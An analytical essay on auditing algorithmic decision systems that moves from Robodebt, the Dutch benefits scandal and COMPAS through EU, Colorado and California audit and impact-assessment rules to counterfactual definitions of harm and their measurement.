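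The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) reports that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The judge wrote that it should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials that many welfare recipients do not earn a steady income. Many who received demands were "ill-equipped to properly understand or to challenge" them. People who wrote to the court described financial hardship, shame at being branded cheats and, in some cases, the suicide of a relative.

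The government withdrew the debts, promised refunds and paid A$112 million in a first settlement. In June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, quoted a royal commission that had already called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

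Averaging gave wrong results for anyone with irregular earnings, whatever their race or sex. An auditor might well have found that the false debts affected some groups more than others, since casual work is probably more common in some groups. But even if the department had spread the errors evenly across groups, the debts would still have had no legal basis.

In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined whether Robodebt was lawful, and that April wrongly concluded that it was. The department then resumed the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the inquiry, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the original proposal for ministers in 2015. It judged both to be serious corrupt conduct, although it lacked the admissible evidence for a prosecution. Officials could deceive an audit with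 broader criteria in the same way if the auditor had to rely on what they chose to disclose.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear path to review, and that independent experts be able to examine the algorithms. It also recommended that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit such systems for fairness, bias and usability, and that the benefits agency start identifying tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues and alert senior officials to them. Otherwise, the agency can lose an appeal and keep making the same mistake in other cases.

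In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused parents of childcare-benefit fraud and ordered them to repay the money. Narayanan uses the affair as his main example of accusations that are based on flawed data and that people cannot appeal. The affair forced the prime minister and his cabinet to resign in January 2021. By the end of 2025, the Dutch redress organisation had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications for compensation. Each parent it recognised as a victim had received at least €30,000, and €40,400 on average. The government's progress report on redress, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*, lists recognition of the injustice as one of the aims, along with payment for the errors and the damage.

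### Systems whose purpose is in question

Appeals and better data can repair a system that is worth having, but COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, raises the question of whether some systems should be used at all. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been labelled high risk. Narayanan asks whether it would be just to jail people before trial because of a score even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity.

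He leaves the question open and lists the objections that would remain. Locking someone up for a crime they might commit arguably means no longer treating them as a person responsible for their own choices. Defendants may be unable to understand or challenge the score. Imprisonment also damages the neighbourhoods many prisoners come from, and a scoring tool may delay deeper reform of the courts.

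Researchers have tested one of these objections with data. Narayanan describes a study in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people whether they would rather be the victim of a given crime or spend a given time in jail. If the answers imply that a month in jail is as bad as being robbed, then detaining someone for a month does more good than harm only if it prevents more than one robbery on average, and very few defendants are that dangerous. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that even short spells in jail do grave harm, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose enough risk to justify that harm. The finding does not involve race. It depends on how people answer an unpleasant hypothetical question, and Narayanan accepts that other methods might give other results.

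*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) uses satire to show that comparing groups can miss serious harms. In the paper, a fictional company uses an algorithm to find elderly people with few social ties, sends drones to collect them, and grinds them into food. The researchers, playing consultants, audit the system for demographic fairness and find that it selects 44.6% of white men but only 0.7% of non-binary Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. The company's engineers gather more data on the rarely selected groups, and after the fix the selection rates for 30 combinations of race and gender range from 41.2% to 56.9%.

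The rate for white men is still 44.6% after the repair. The gap closes because the algorithm now selects far more of everyone else to be killed, and the simple average of the 30 rates rises from 9% to about 50%. A strict auditor could still object, because the impact ratio calculated from the shares of people spared is only 0.73. But comparing groups does not show whether a repair protects more people or kills more.

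The satire also covers the remedies that critics of bias audits usually propose. The drone explains which variables led to the decision and gives the person ten seconds to object. After the person is mulched, relatives have 30 days to appeal, and if they win, the company supplies a replacement elderly person at a discount. An audit that checked for explanations and appeals as well as fairness would therefore also pass the system. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026) updates the satire with a language model that different societies can steer toward their own preferences about whom to mulch.

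### Why fairness became the dominant frame

Narayanan spent about five years co-writing a textbook on fairness in machine learning and came away disillusioned. His essay argues that discrimination became the central complaint about algorithms, out of many possible ones, because that focus suited nearly everyone involved.

By one insider's account, which he calls broad-brush, the focus on bias suited many groups. Computer scientists got a problem they could state in mathematics without studying the organisation around the software. Legal scholars could apply established law to new puzzles, and businesses had a liability to avoid. Journalists found that readers grasp a racial disparity at once but seldom react the same way to missing appeal procedures. Campaigners could draw fresh attention to old inequalities, because bias is easier to measure in one central program than in thousands of separate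 human decisions. People who favoured redistribution could present a political demand as a technical correction. Vendors found a fairness test far less threatening than a call to reform hiring or policing, and they could often meet it with small adjustments. The account fits the hiring industry, where vendors advertise their bias audits and say little about validity.

Among the movement's achievements, he finds only a few cases in which discrimination explained the harm and someone corrected it. Facebook changed how it delivers advertisements, Amazon scrapped a résumé screener that was biased by gender, and a British police force altered a risk tool that flagged too many people from poor areas. In most other cases, he argues, the disparity was a symptom of a failing institution, the real problem was the lack of appeals, or people disagreed about politics. In 2016, for instance, white residents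 were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it chose the areas by cost and efficiency. He thinks the public should debate how far a retailer must make up for a history of segregation, and that a fairness formula cannot settle the question.

The "category error" in Narayanan's title is treating fairness as a statistical property of an algorithm. He thinks it is a property of the whole decision process, including the officials who read the score and the rules they follow. After Kentucky gave judges risk scores to use in setting bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, even though the scores were no more biased than the judges had been. Judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient, while judges in racially mixed cities changed less. Within any one county, release increased by similar amounts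 for both groups. An auditor who examined only the scores would have missed this difference in how judges responded to them.

In his book *Algorithmic Realism*, Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues for judging an algorithm by its effects in the world. He calls this approach "realism" and the usual way of teaching and practising data science "formalism". He told Hendrix (2026), in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, that a tool can satisfy measures of accuracy and fairness and still fail because the people meant to use it misunderstand the information or never wanted it. Green learned this early in his career, when he helped build a model to predict which properties in Memphis needed investment, but the city turned out to have no money to act on the predictions.

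These arguments combine two complaints, one about where auditors measure and one about what they compare. In Kentucky, an audit of the scores would have missed the harm, but the harm was still a difference between racial groups, so a bias audit of releases would have found it. If COMPAS had shown no racial disparity, no comparison between groups would have revealed what was wrong with detaining people based on their scores, wherever the auditor had measured.

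### What a better bias audit could catch

Obermeyer and colleagues found the faulty target in the health-care case by comparing Black and white patients, which is a reason not to set group comparisons aside. They told the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then worked with the company on a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758, without any adjustment of scores for race.

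The comparison worked because the researchers had first asked what the score was for. They compared patients' diagnoses and laboratory results. When they compared costs instead, they found almost no difference between the groups. An auditor who accepts the developer's target without question will repeat the developer's mistake. Comparing groups also reveals a wrong target only if that target serves one group worse than others. If hospitals had spent equally on equally sick Black and white patients, the cost model would still have passed over people whose serious illnesses were cheap to treat, and comparing the races would not have revealed this.

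Auditors can also compare the data behind a model, and the people it is used on, with the local population, as Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders do. Their paper, *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*, points out that an employer that hires 50 of 100 male applicants and one of two female applicants has a perfect impact ratio. Comparing those applicants with the local population would prompt an auditor to ask why so few women applied. Galdon Clavell's firm sells audits of this kind, but the example doesn't depend on its product. This wider comparison can find discrimination that begins before anyone applies, but it gives no evidence that the 51 people hired can do the job.

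The Dutch scandal involved discrimination as well as missing appeals. The tax authority used applicants' nationality in its risk scoring, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority found discriminatory in 2020. A competent bias audit could have caught this, and officials might then have shut the system down. They might equally have removed nationality from the model and kept using it, and parents it wrongly flagged would still have had no effective way to answer the accusation.

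Auditors who find bias can also cite discrimination law. Narayanan credits public scrutiny and legal action, or the threat of it, for the few remedies that did follow. An auditor who reports that a hiring tool predicts nothing may have no statute to cite, and the employer can ignore the finding. That is a good reason to keep bias audits, but other laws can also apply. The Australian government had to withdraw A$1.763 billion in Robodebt claims because it had no legal basis for them. Raji and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product without proving intent to deceive.

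Such laws cover some harms much better than others. In 2021, the Federal Court of Australia thought that people who had repaid false debts had a good case for getting their money back, but that claims for distress faced a considerable risk of failing. The later A$475 million settlement does compensate people for harm, but it did not come from a ruling that the government owed the money.

Equal results across groups do not make an illegitimate purpose legitimate. If the mulching company fixed every disparity a bias audit found, its drones would still collect people, at the same rate for every group. The case for narrow audits is strongest here, because an auditor has no special authority to decide whether a state may jail people for crimes they have not committed. But the auditor can find out whether anyone with that authority made the decision. Narayanan gives the example of algorithms that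 allocate donated organs. In his view, they have put the total benefit to patients ahead of other moral considerations, such as who most deserves a transplant, with little public awareness or debate. An auditor could establish who set that priority, and whether the public had any say in it, without ruling on whether it was right.

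## Which harms the law tells auditors to examine

An auditor looking beyond bias can start with the harms that the law already requires someone to examine. Laws differ in which harms they list, who must assess them, and whether an independent auditor checks the result. New York City's Local Law 144 covers one harm, unequal selection by race or sex, and requires an independent auditor to calculate it. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers far more harms and also requires independent audits, so its audit reports are the best evidence so far on whether hired auditors can judge harms other than bias.

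### The Digital Services Act's list

The DSA's strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month, about a tenth of the population. The rules cover Meta, X, TikTok and the shopping sites Temu and AliExpress, among others. In August 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these rules, added ChatGPT as a search engine and Reddit and Roblox as platforms, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*.

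Article 34 of the Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), requires each company to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that come from the design or use of its service, including its algorithms. It must do so every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The Act does not define "systemic risk", as the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom points out, but it lists four areas: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being. Non-discrimination is one of the fundamental rights, so a bias audit covers only part of one area.

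A list this broad can cover new harms without new legislation. In this year's assessments, Google added the risk that people turn to AI when thinking about suicide, and Snapchat added the recruitment of children into crime, as Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. But the Act doesn't specify how to measure most of the harms on the list. A feed that shows a lonely teenager one sad video after another may well damage her mental well-being, but Article 34 doesn't specify how many teenagers must be harmed, how badly, or which alternative feed to use for comparison.

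### What the auditor has to judge

Every year the company must hire an independent auditor to check whether it has met this and its other duties under the Act, including Article 35's requirement to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for the auditor's work. For each duty, the auditor reaches a positive, positive with comments, or negative conclusion, and must have a high but not absolute level of confidence in it.

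On paper, the regulation requires the auditor to judge substance as well as procedure. The auditor must consider whether the company identified the right risks, weighed their probability and severity appropriately, and tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. The auditor must also compare how the company dealt with each risk before and after it introduced countermeasures.

But the regulation also requires auditors to base their audit criteria on the benchmarks the company uses to monitor its own compliance. Suppose a video platform's benchmark is that its staff review 95% of reported self-harm videos within 24 hours, and the auditor finds that they reviewed 96% in time. If she thinks the company complied but the benchmark is too narrow because it ignores unreported videos, the regulation requires her to conclude "positive with comments", which is still a pass. That conclusion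 would not show whether teenagers now see fewer self-harm videos.

The rules on testing leave a similar gap. Auditors must always test the company's internal controls, such as its procedure for approving new features. But when they audit risk assessment and mitigation, they must test the algorithms only if they have reasonable doubts or think testing is necessary. An auditor who is satisfied with the documents can therefore finish without running any experiments on the recommender system.

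### What the published audits concluded

Nineteen companies published their first audits at the end of 2024, and the accounting firms Deloitte, EY and KPMG carried out 17 of them. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 and found that the auditors mostly checked procedure. They checked whether the company had a documented process for assessing risks, whether it had linked each risk to a countermeasure, and whether its paperwork broadly matched the Act. Most conclusions on Articles 34 and 35 were positive or positive with comments.

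The auditors' treatment of new features is typical. A company must assess a feature's risks before launch if the feature is likely to have a "critical impact". The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this assessment. In these recommendations, the auditors did not name any feature that the company should have assessed but hadn't. To do so, they would have had to decide how large an impact must be to count as critical.

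Auditors gave no opinion on Articles 34 and 35 for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Commission was already investigating these services, and an industry group to which the three accounting firms belong had advised auditors to withhold an opinion in many such cases, saying that the Commission may have important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them, and he cites a legal scholar who doubts that the Act allows them to withhold an opinion at all.

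The consultancy FTI, which audited X, ignored this advice and was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on either article. It found that X had not properly analysed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of its data-related risks but did not produce it. FTI also criticised X's analysis of its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X had counted the policy only as a safeguard, and FTI expected X to consider whether leaving the posts up also created risk. FTI did not measure how much harm the posts did.

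X refused to carry out the recommendations on these articles, citing the Commission's unfinished investigation, and then replaced its auditor with BDO, which belongs to the industry group. The previous auditor had given a critical opinion, but BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. The Act does not require a company to keep its auditor, and regular rotation can protect an auditor's independence.

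KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compared the second-round audits of 23 services. KPMG also audits platforms under the Act, so it has an interest in how the system looks. On the central duty to identify and assess risks, 32% of conclusions were positive, 45% were positive with comments and 5% were negative, while in 18% of cases the auditor could not reach a conclusion. On the duty to keep the supporting documents, 87% were positive, compared with 79% across all of the Act's duties. KPMG attributes the many comments on Articles 34 and 35 to their broad and subjective wording. Nineteen of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion, but this is weak evidence about risk assessment, because one negative conclusion on any duty makes the overall opinion negative.

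Auditors have sometimes judged a product's design. In the second round, auditors found that one platform broke the ban on manipulative interfaces by using infinite scroll and time-limited promotions. In the third, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. FTI rejected Pornhub's argument that checking every visitor's age would threaten adults' privacy and push people toward less safe sites. Both findings concern more specific subjects than "systemic risk". On minors, auditors can now also use the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a standard that the audited company did not write.

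Outside researchers have criticized the company assessments as well as the audits. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* found that the first round largely neglected how platform design contributes to risk and was vague about data, metrics and methods. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law studied three rounds and concluded in EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that the assessments, in their present form, are unlikely to provide meaningful accountability. A company that writes its own assessment can also direct attention away from its own role in a harm. The Commission is investigating X over sexual images that its chatbot Grok generated without the subjects' consent. X's 2026 assessment covers synthetic intimate images, but Scott and Jahangir report that it treats them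 mostly as content made with AI elsewhere.

### Where the regulator did its own testing

The European Commission has been more willing than the auditors to say that a company misjudged a harm. In May 2026 it fined Temu €200 million for failing to properly assess the risk of illegal products on its site. According to *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service, and seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal goods.

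To establish this, the Commission had an independent organisation buy products from Temu and test them. A very high share of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and a high share of the baby toys contained too much of a restricted chemical or had parts that could suffocate a child. The testers chose which products to buy, so their results do not give a failure rate for everything on Temu. However, customs and market-surveillance data also showed high rates of non-compliance in the same categories. An auditor could have commissioned a similar test, since the delegated regulation allows auditors to collect their own evidence.

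The four services whose first auditors gave no opinion on Articles 34 and 35 have since faced scrutiny over the same articles. The Commission fined AliExpress €550 million in July 2026 (European Commission, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). In November it reached a preliminary finding against TikTok over "rabbit holes", in which the app recommends one video after another about sadness, isolation or body image. Isola (2026) notes in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the finding could affect other large platforms with similar feeds.

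On 3 December the European Commission made a preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that millions of these advertisements appeared billions of times in the EU. Meta had identified the risk, which stayed largely unchanged through its first four annual assessments. TikTok and Meta can still contest the findings.

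The AliExpress decision came more than a year and a half after the first audits, and customers could still buy unsafe products in the meantime. Auditors could argue that these cases prove they were right to wait, because the Commission had evidence and powers that they lacked. But an early negative opinion would not have bound the Commission, which makes its own legal findings.

### The AI Act's fundamental-rights assessment

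Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also requires certain deployers to write a fundamental-rights impact assessment before they first use a "high-risk" AI system, a category that includes software for hiring, deciding benefit claims and policing. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, and which specific harms it could cause them. They must also explain how humans will oversee the system and what will happen if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

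Deployers have to work from the EU's fundamental rights because the Act has no separate list of harms for this purpose. These rights include privacy, non-discrimination, the rights of the child and the right to an effective remedy. A thorough benefits agency would therefore have to consider whether people could contest its decisions, which comparing error rates would not reveal.

Article 27 applies to public bodies, to private organisations that provide public services, and to companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that screens résumés does not have to write the assessment, even though the Act classes its software as high-risk. A scheme like Robodebt, whose central step was to divide an annual income by 26, might also fall outside Article 27, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that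 only carries out rules people have written.

The deployer must notify a public authority of the results but does not have to hire an independent auditor to check them. *Addressing the regulatory gap* criticizes this reliance on self-assessment and contrasts it with the DSA's annual audits. It also objects that the AI Act gives researchers and campaign groups no right of access to data or models, so outsiders would struggle to find a harm the deployer had left out.

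There is no record yet of how well the assessments work. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that Article 27 covers and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery.

### How Colorado and California narrowed their rules

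Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the first broad state AI law in the United States. It covered AI used in important decisions about jobs, health care, education and housing, but addressed one harm, "algorithmic discrimination". According to Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers*, it would have required risk-management programmes, impact assessments, annual reviews and disclosures about discrimination. The organisation using the AI would have carried out the assessments itself, without an independent auditor.

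None of this took effect. Legislators tried and failed to amend the law in 2025, and postponed its start from February to June 2026. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis, who had expressed reservations when he signed the original, signed a replacement. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to concern about overregulation and notes that the new law drops the impact assessment. Deployers will therefore not have to assess any harms, including the one the original law specified. The remaining duties cover transparency, documentation and consumer rights, and apply when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*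 (2026).

Connecticut's new law on hiring tools also relies on disclosure. From October 2027, employers must tell applicants what a tool is for and what data it uses. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that earlier versions of the bill would also have made employers tell people about a right to opt out and give them the main reasons for a rejection. Legislators removed both requirements. The law does not require a bias audit, but a court hearing a discrimination claim may consider whether the employer tested for bias, which gives employers some reason to test.

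California's rules still cover a longer list of harms. Under regulations from the California Privacy Protection Agency that took effect in January 2026, a business must write a risk assessment before it uses automated technology to make a significant decision about someone, such as one about a job or a loan. The assessment must weigh the benefits against the negative effects on consumers' privacy. The agency interprets privacy broadly, since its examples of negative effects include discrimination, lost economic opportunities, physical injury, damage to reputation, and psychological harm such as anxiety or shame.

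These are effects that a business "may" consider, so it can leave one out and still comply if it has identified the relevant effects in some other way. A 2023 draft also included "constitutional harms", such as discouraging people from speaking freely, taking part in politics or joining a union, but the agency dropped them from the final list. The final rules on automated decisions apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which gives employers some of the same room to exempt themselves as in New York City. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess activities that were already under way when the rules took effect. They must then submit summary information to the agency, but no independent auditor has to check the assessments.

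### When assessing harm becomes compelled speech

A US state that tried to copy Article 34 would probably run into the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. California had this problem with its Age-Appropriate Design Code, a 2022 law on online services that children are likely to use. The law required companies to assess, among other things, whether a feature could expose children to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce that risk. NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, challenged the law in court.

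In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this duty was likely unconstitutional. A company that writes such an assessment has to form an opinion about which lawful content is harmful and report it on the state's orders. It then has to act on that opinion, which could mean restricting the content. NetChoice said the duty turned companies into "roving censors". The American Civil Liberties Union, which had no commercial stake in the case, also welcomed the decision.

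The court objected to the kind of risk that companies had to assess, and suggested that the state might be able to make them measure and report other risks. The ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions* similarly stressed that privacy rules unrelated to content are often constitutional. On this reasoning, a state has a much better chance of defending a duty to report selection rates, false accusations or data leaks than a duty to assess how a news feed affects civic discourse.

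Later rulings have gone partly in California's favour. In September 2025 the same court upheld another state law, on addictive social media feeds for children (Johnson, 2026). In *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, Johnson, who filed a brief supporting the Design Code, reads the court's recent decisions as a guide to writing laws that survive legal challenges.

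In March 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted part of a second, broader injunction against the Design Code and left the rest in place, in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026). NetChoice had not shown that the law's definition of who it covers, or its provision on estimating users' ages, should be blocked entirely on free-speech grounds. But the court agreed that the restrictions on using children's data and the ban on manipulative design were probably too vague to enforce, according to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026). These holdings leave the 2024 objection to assessing harmful content in place and add another problem for broad laws. If the wording is too vague for an auditor to know what to test, a company may not know how to comply either.

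These rulings limit what a government can compel. Outside researchers can still study whether a feed harms teenagers, and a company can still hire someone to study it.

### Broad lists, narrow lists and who checks them

| Law | Harms to assess | Who assesses them | Independent auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Illegal content; harm to rights, elections, security, health, children and well-being | The platform | Yes, every year |
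| AI Act, Article 27 (from December 2027) | Harm to fundamental rights | Public bodies and some companies that use the system | No |
| California privacy rules | Open list, including discrimination and economic, physical and psychological harm | The business | No |
| Colorado's 2024 law (repealed) | Discrimination | The organisation using the system | No |
| Colorado's 2026 law (from January 2027) | No impact assessment | – | No |
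| Local Law 144 | Unequal selection by race and sex | The auditor | Yes, every year |

Under the three laws with broad lists of harms, the organisation that might be causing harm is the first to assess it. Of these, only the DSA requires an independent review of that assessment, and its auditors have mostly reviewed how the company reached its judgment. Only Local Law 144, which has the narrowest list, requires someone independent to measure the effect itself. A short list doesn't guarantee independent checking, though, since Colorado's original law covered only discrimination and would still have let organisations assess themselves.

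The difference has a lot to do with criteria. New York City gives auditors a formula but no pass mark. The DSA describes what to examine in phrases such as "civic discourse" and refers auditors to the company's own benchmarks. This contrast supports Lam and colleagues' case for narrow audits.

But in the Temu case, the testers got clear answers even though the law's list was very broad, because product-safety law already limits the chemicals in a toy and the size of its detachable parts. No comparable law limits how many sad videos a feed may show a lonely teenager. For harms of that kind, someone first has to decide what counts as harm and how much is too much.

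## Deciding what counts as being harmed

An auditor can compare two groups' selection rates under the same system without defining harm. To find out whether the system harms people, the auditor has to compare how they fare with how they would have fared otherwise, or with some standard of how they should fare. Writers on the subject rarely specify which. Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, observe that the overwhelming majority of articles about algorithmic harm never define the word. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about how to define it, and Ben Bradley concluded that the concept was a "Frankensteinian jumble" that should be replaced.

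### Worse off than otherwise

The most widely accepted definition of harm is counterfactual. An action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not happened. Suppose a fraud-detection system wrongly stops a woman's benefits and she loses her flat. The loss of the flat counts as part of the harm if she would have kept it had her benefits continued. But if her landlord was about to evict her anyway to sell the building, the system harmed her only by stopping her benefits.

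To use this definition, an auditor needs an account of what makes a person better or worse off. Altman, Wood and Vayena (2018), in *A Harm-Reduction Framework for Algorithmic Fairness*, use well-being. They argue that anyone evaluating an algorithm's fairness must consider its foreseeable effects on individuals' well-being, and that counterfactual methods from statistics can define and estimate those effects. In a talk on the work, Altman named four main dimensions of well-being: wealth, health, life satisfaction and the meaningful choices open to a person. This list comes from live notes of the talk on Joho the Blog, *A Harm-reduction framework for algorithmic accountability*, and the blogger warns that they may contain mistakes.

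For a risk score such as COMPAS, an auditor following this approach would first ask how the score changes a judge's decision. The auditor would then estimate how a jail term affects the defendant's income, health and choices over the following years, compared with the life the defendant would have led otherwise. Groups with equal error rates can still suffer unequal harm. According to the blog's notes, the speakers pointed out that juveniles have more years for a sentence to damage than adults do, so the same rate of wrongful detention burdens them more.

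Altman and colleagues call a decision unfair if it predictably harms some people out of all proportion to the benefits it brings elsewhere, or if disadvantaged groups bear more of the harm. Under the first test, a system can be unfair even if it treats every demographic group alike.

*Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification* (Jenkins and Nericcio, 2023) divides well-being using the "capabilities approach" of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, which judges a life by what the person is able to do and be. An evaluator would choose the capabilities relevant to the system's purpose, such as bodily health, and record the effects on each in a scorecard. Someone still has to weigh the entries. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital must choose between two programs that detect eye disease in diabetics and make different mistakes. False alarms would lead to unnecessary treatment, and missed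 cases would lead to later, less effective treatment. The hospital cannot determine from error counts alone which program harms patients more.

### Compared with what

The baseline is the situation an auditor compares a person's outcome with. Suppose an agency's fraud software wrongly stops payments to 50 of every 1,000 honest claimants. Caseworkers previously did the job and wrongly stopped payments to 80. Another program the agency could have bought requests a payslip first and wrongly stops payments to only 10.

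If the agency did no screening, no honest claimant would lose a payment, so the software harms 50 people compared with no screening. Compared with the caseworkers, it wrongly stops payments to 30 fewer people, although it may have stopped payments to some people the caseworkers would have cleared. Compared with the other program, it leaves at least 40 people worse off.

All three comparisons are accurate, but they serve different purposes. A government deciding whether to screen claims at all needs the first, while an agency deciding whether to go back to caseworkers needs the second. The third helps in judging whether the agency could have avoided the harm. In hiring, "no tool" may not be realistic, because an employer with 2,000 applications has to reject most of them somehow. Joho the Blog reports a similar point from the talk, that judges who decide without a COMPAS score are biased too,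 so discarding COMPAS might make things worse.

The owner of a system and the people it affects may have good reasons to prefer different baselines for judging harm. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) imagine a hospital whose software detects brain tumours more accurately than doctors do, but misses one that a doctor would probably have caught, and the patient dies. His family compares his death with the diagnosis a doctor would have made. The hospital replies that using the software is the best policy overall, and that his death should be compared with other outcomes possible under that policy.

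Sometimes nobody has observed the baseline. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, compared harm to children when staff decided alone, when they decided with an algorithm's help, and when the algorithm decided alone. The researchers observed only the first two. For the third, they had to make an assumption about children whose cases staff had taken up but the algorithm would have turned away. They assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that these children would have fared just as well if turned away. They acknowledge that this guaranteed the algorithm alone would do better than staff alone.

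The choice of baseline can also make a harm count as zero. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) measure harm against a chosen "default action" in *Counterfactual harm*, and any action causes zero harm compared with itself. If an agency has used its software for five years and the auditor takes "current practice" as the baseline, the software is compared with itself and will appear harmless. The auditor therefore has to specify which practice the baseline refers to, and as of what date.

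### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues use a medical example to show how average results can conceal harm. Half of the patients with a disease survive without treatment. Treatment 1 has a 60% chance of curing a patient and otherwise does nothing. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction.

| Out of 100 patients | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
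|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Would have died untreated, but live | – | 30 | 40 |
| Would have lived untreated, but die | – | 0 | 10 |

Suppose that 50 of 100 patients would die of a disease if untreated. Treatment 1 saves 30 of these 50. Treatment 2 kills 20 of the 100 patients through an allergic reaction. If the allergy is equally common among those who would and would not have survived untreated, 10 of the 20 would have died of the disease anyway, and the other 10 would have lived without treatment. Both treatments save 30 people on balance, so they look equal if only survival rates are compared. The researchers write that doctors systematically favour the first.

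They propose building that preference into a decision by subtracting a penalty for harm. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, where λ is the extra weight given to harm. Treatment 1 therefore scores higher whenever λ is above zero. They also applied the method to a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, in which a dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced the benefit by 2% and the harm by 90%.

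Auditors can find the same pattern in software. An agency could add a program that only reinstates payments its caseworkers have wrongly stopped, or it could replace the caseworkers with a program that makes fewer mistakes, but affecting different people. Both options might leave the same number of honest claimants unpaid, but only the second would stop payments to people the caseworkers would have kept paying.

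The conclusion about the treatments depends on comparing them with no treatment. The baseline could instead be whatever would have been best for each patient, known with hindsight. Under each treatment, 20 in 100 patients die, and under the same assumptions the other treatment would have saved 16 of those 20. By that standard, treatment 1 no longer "harms nobody", and the two treatments are equally harmful.

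### Why outcome data give only a range

A patient either takes a treatment or goes without it, so nobody can observe whether the treatment changed that patient's outcome. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that, except in special cases, nobody can determine what share of people a change has harmed, even with unlimited data from a perfect experiment. If the click rate on a web page is 50% both before and after a redesign, the redesign may have affected nobody, or it may have made half the users start clicking and the other half stop.

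The data do limit how large or small the share of people harmed can be. If p is the share who do well under the baseline and q is the share who do well under the new system, the share harmed is at least p − q (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p and 1 − q. For both treatments, p is 0.5 and q is 0.8, so a trial would show only that each harms between 0% and 20% of patients. The figures of 0% and 10% come from knowing how the treatments work.

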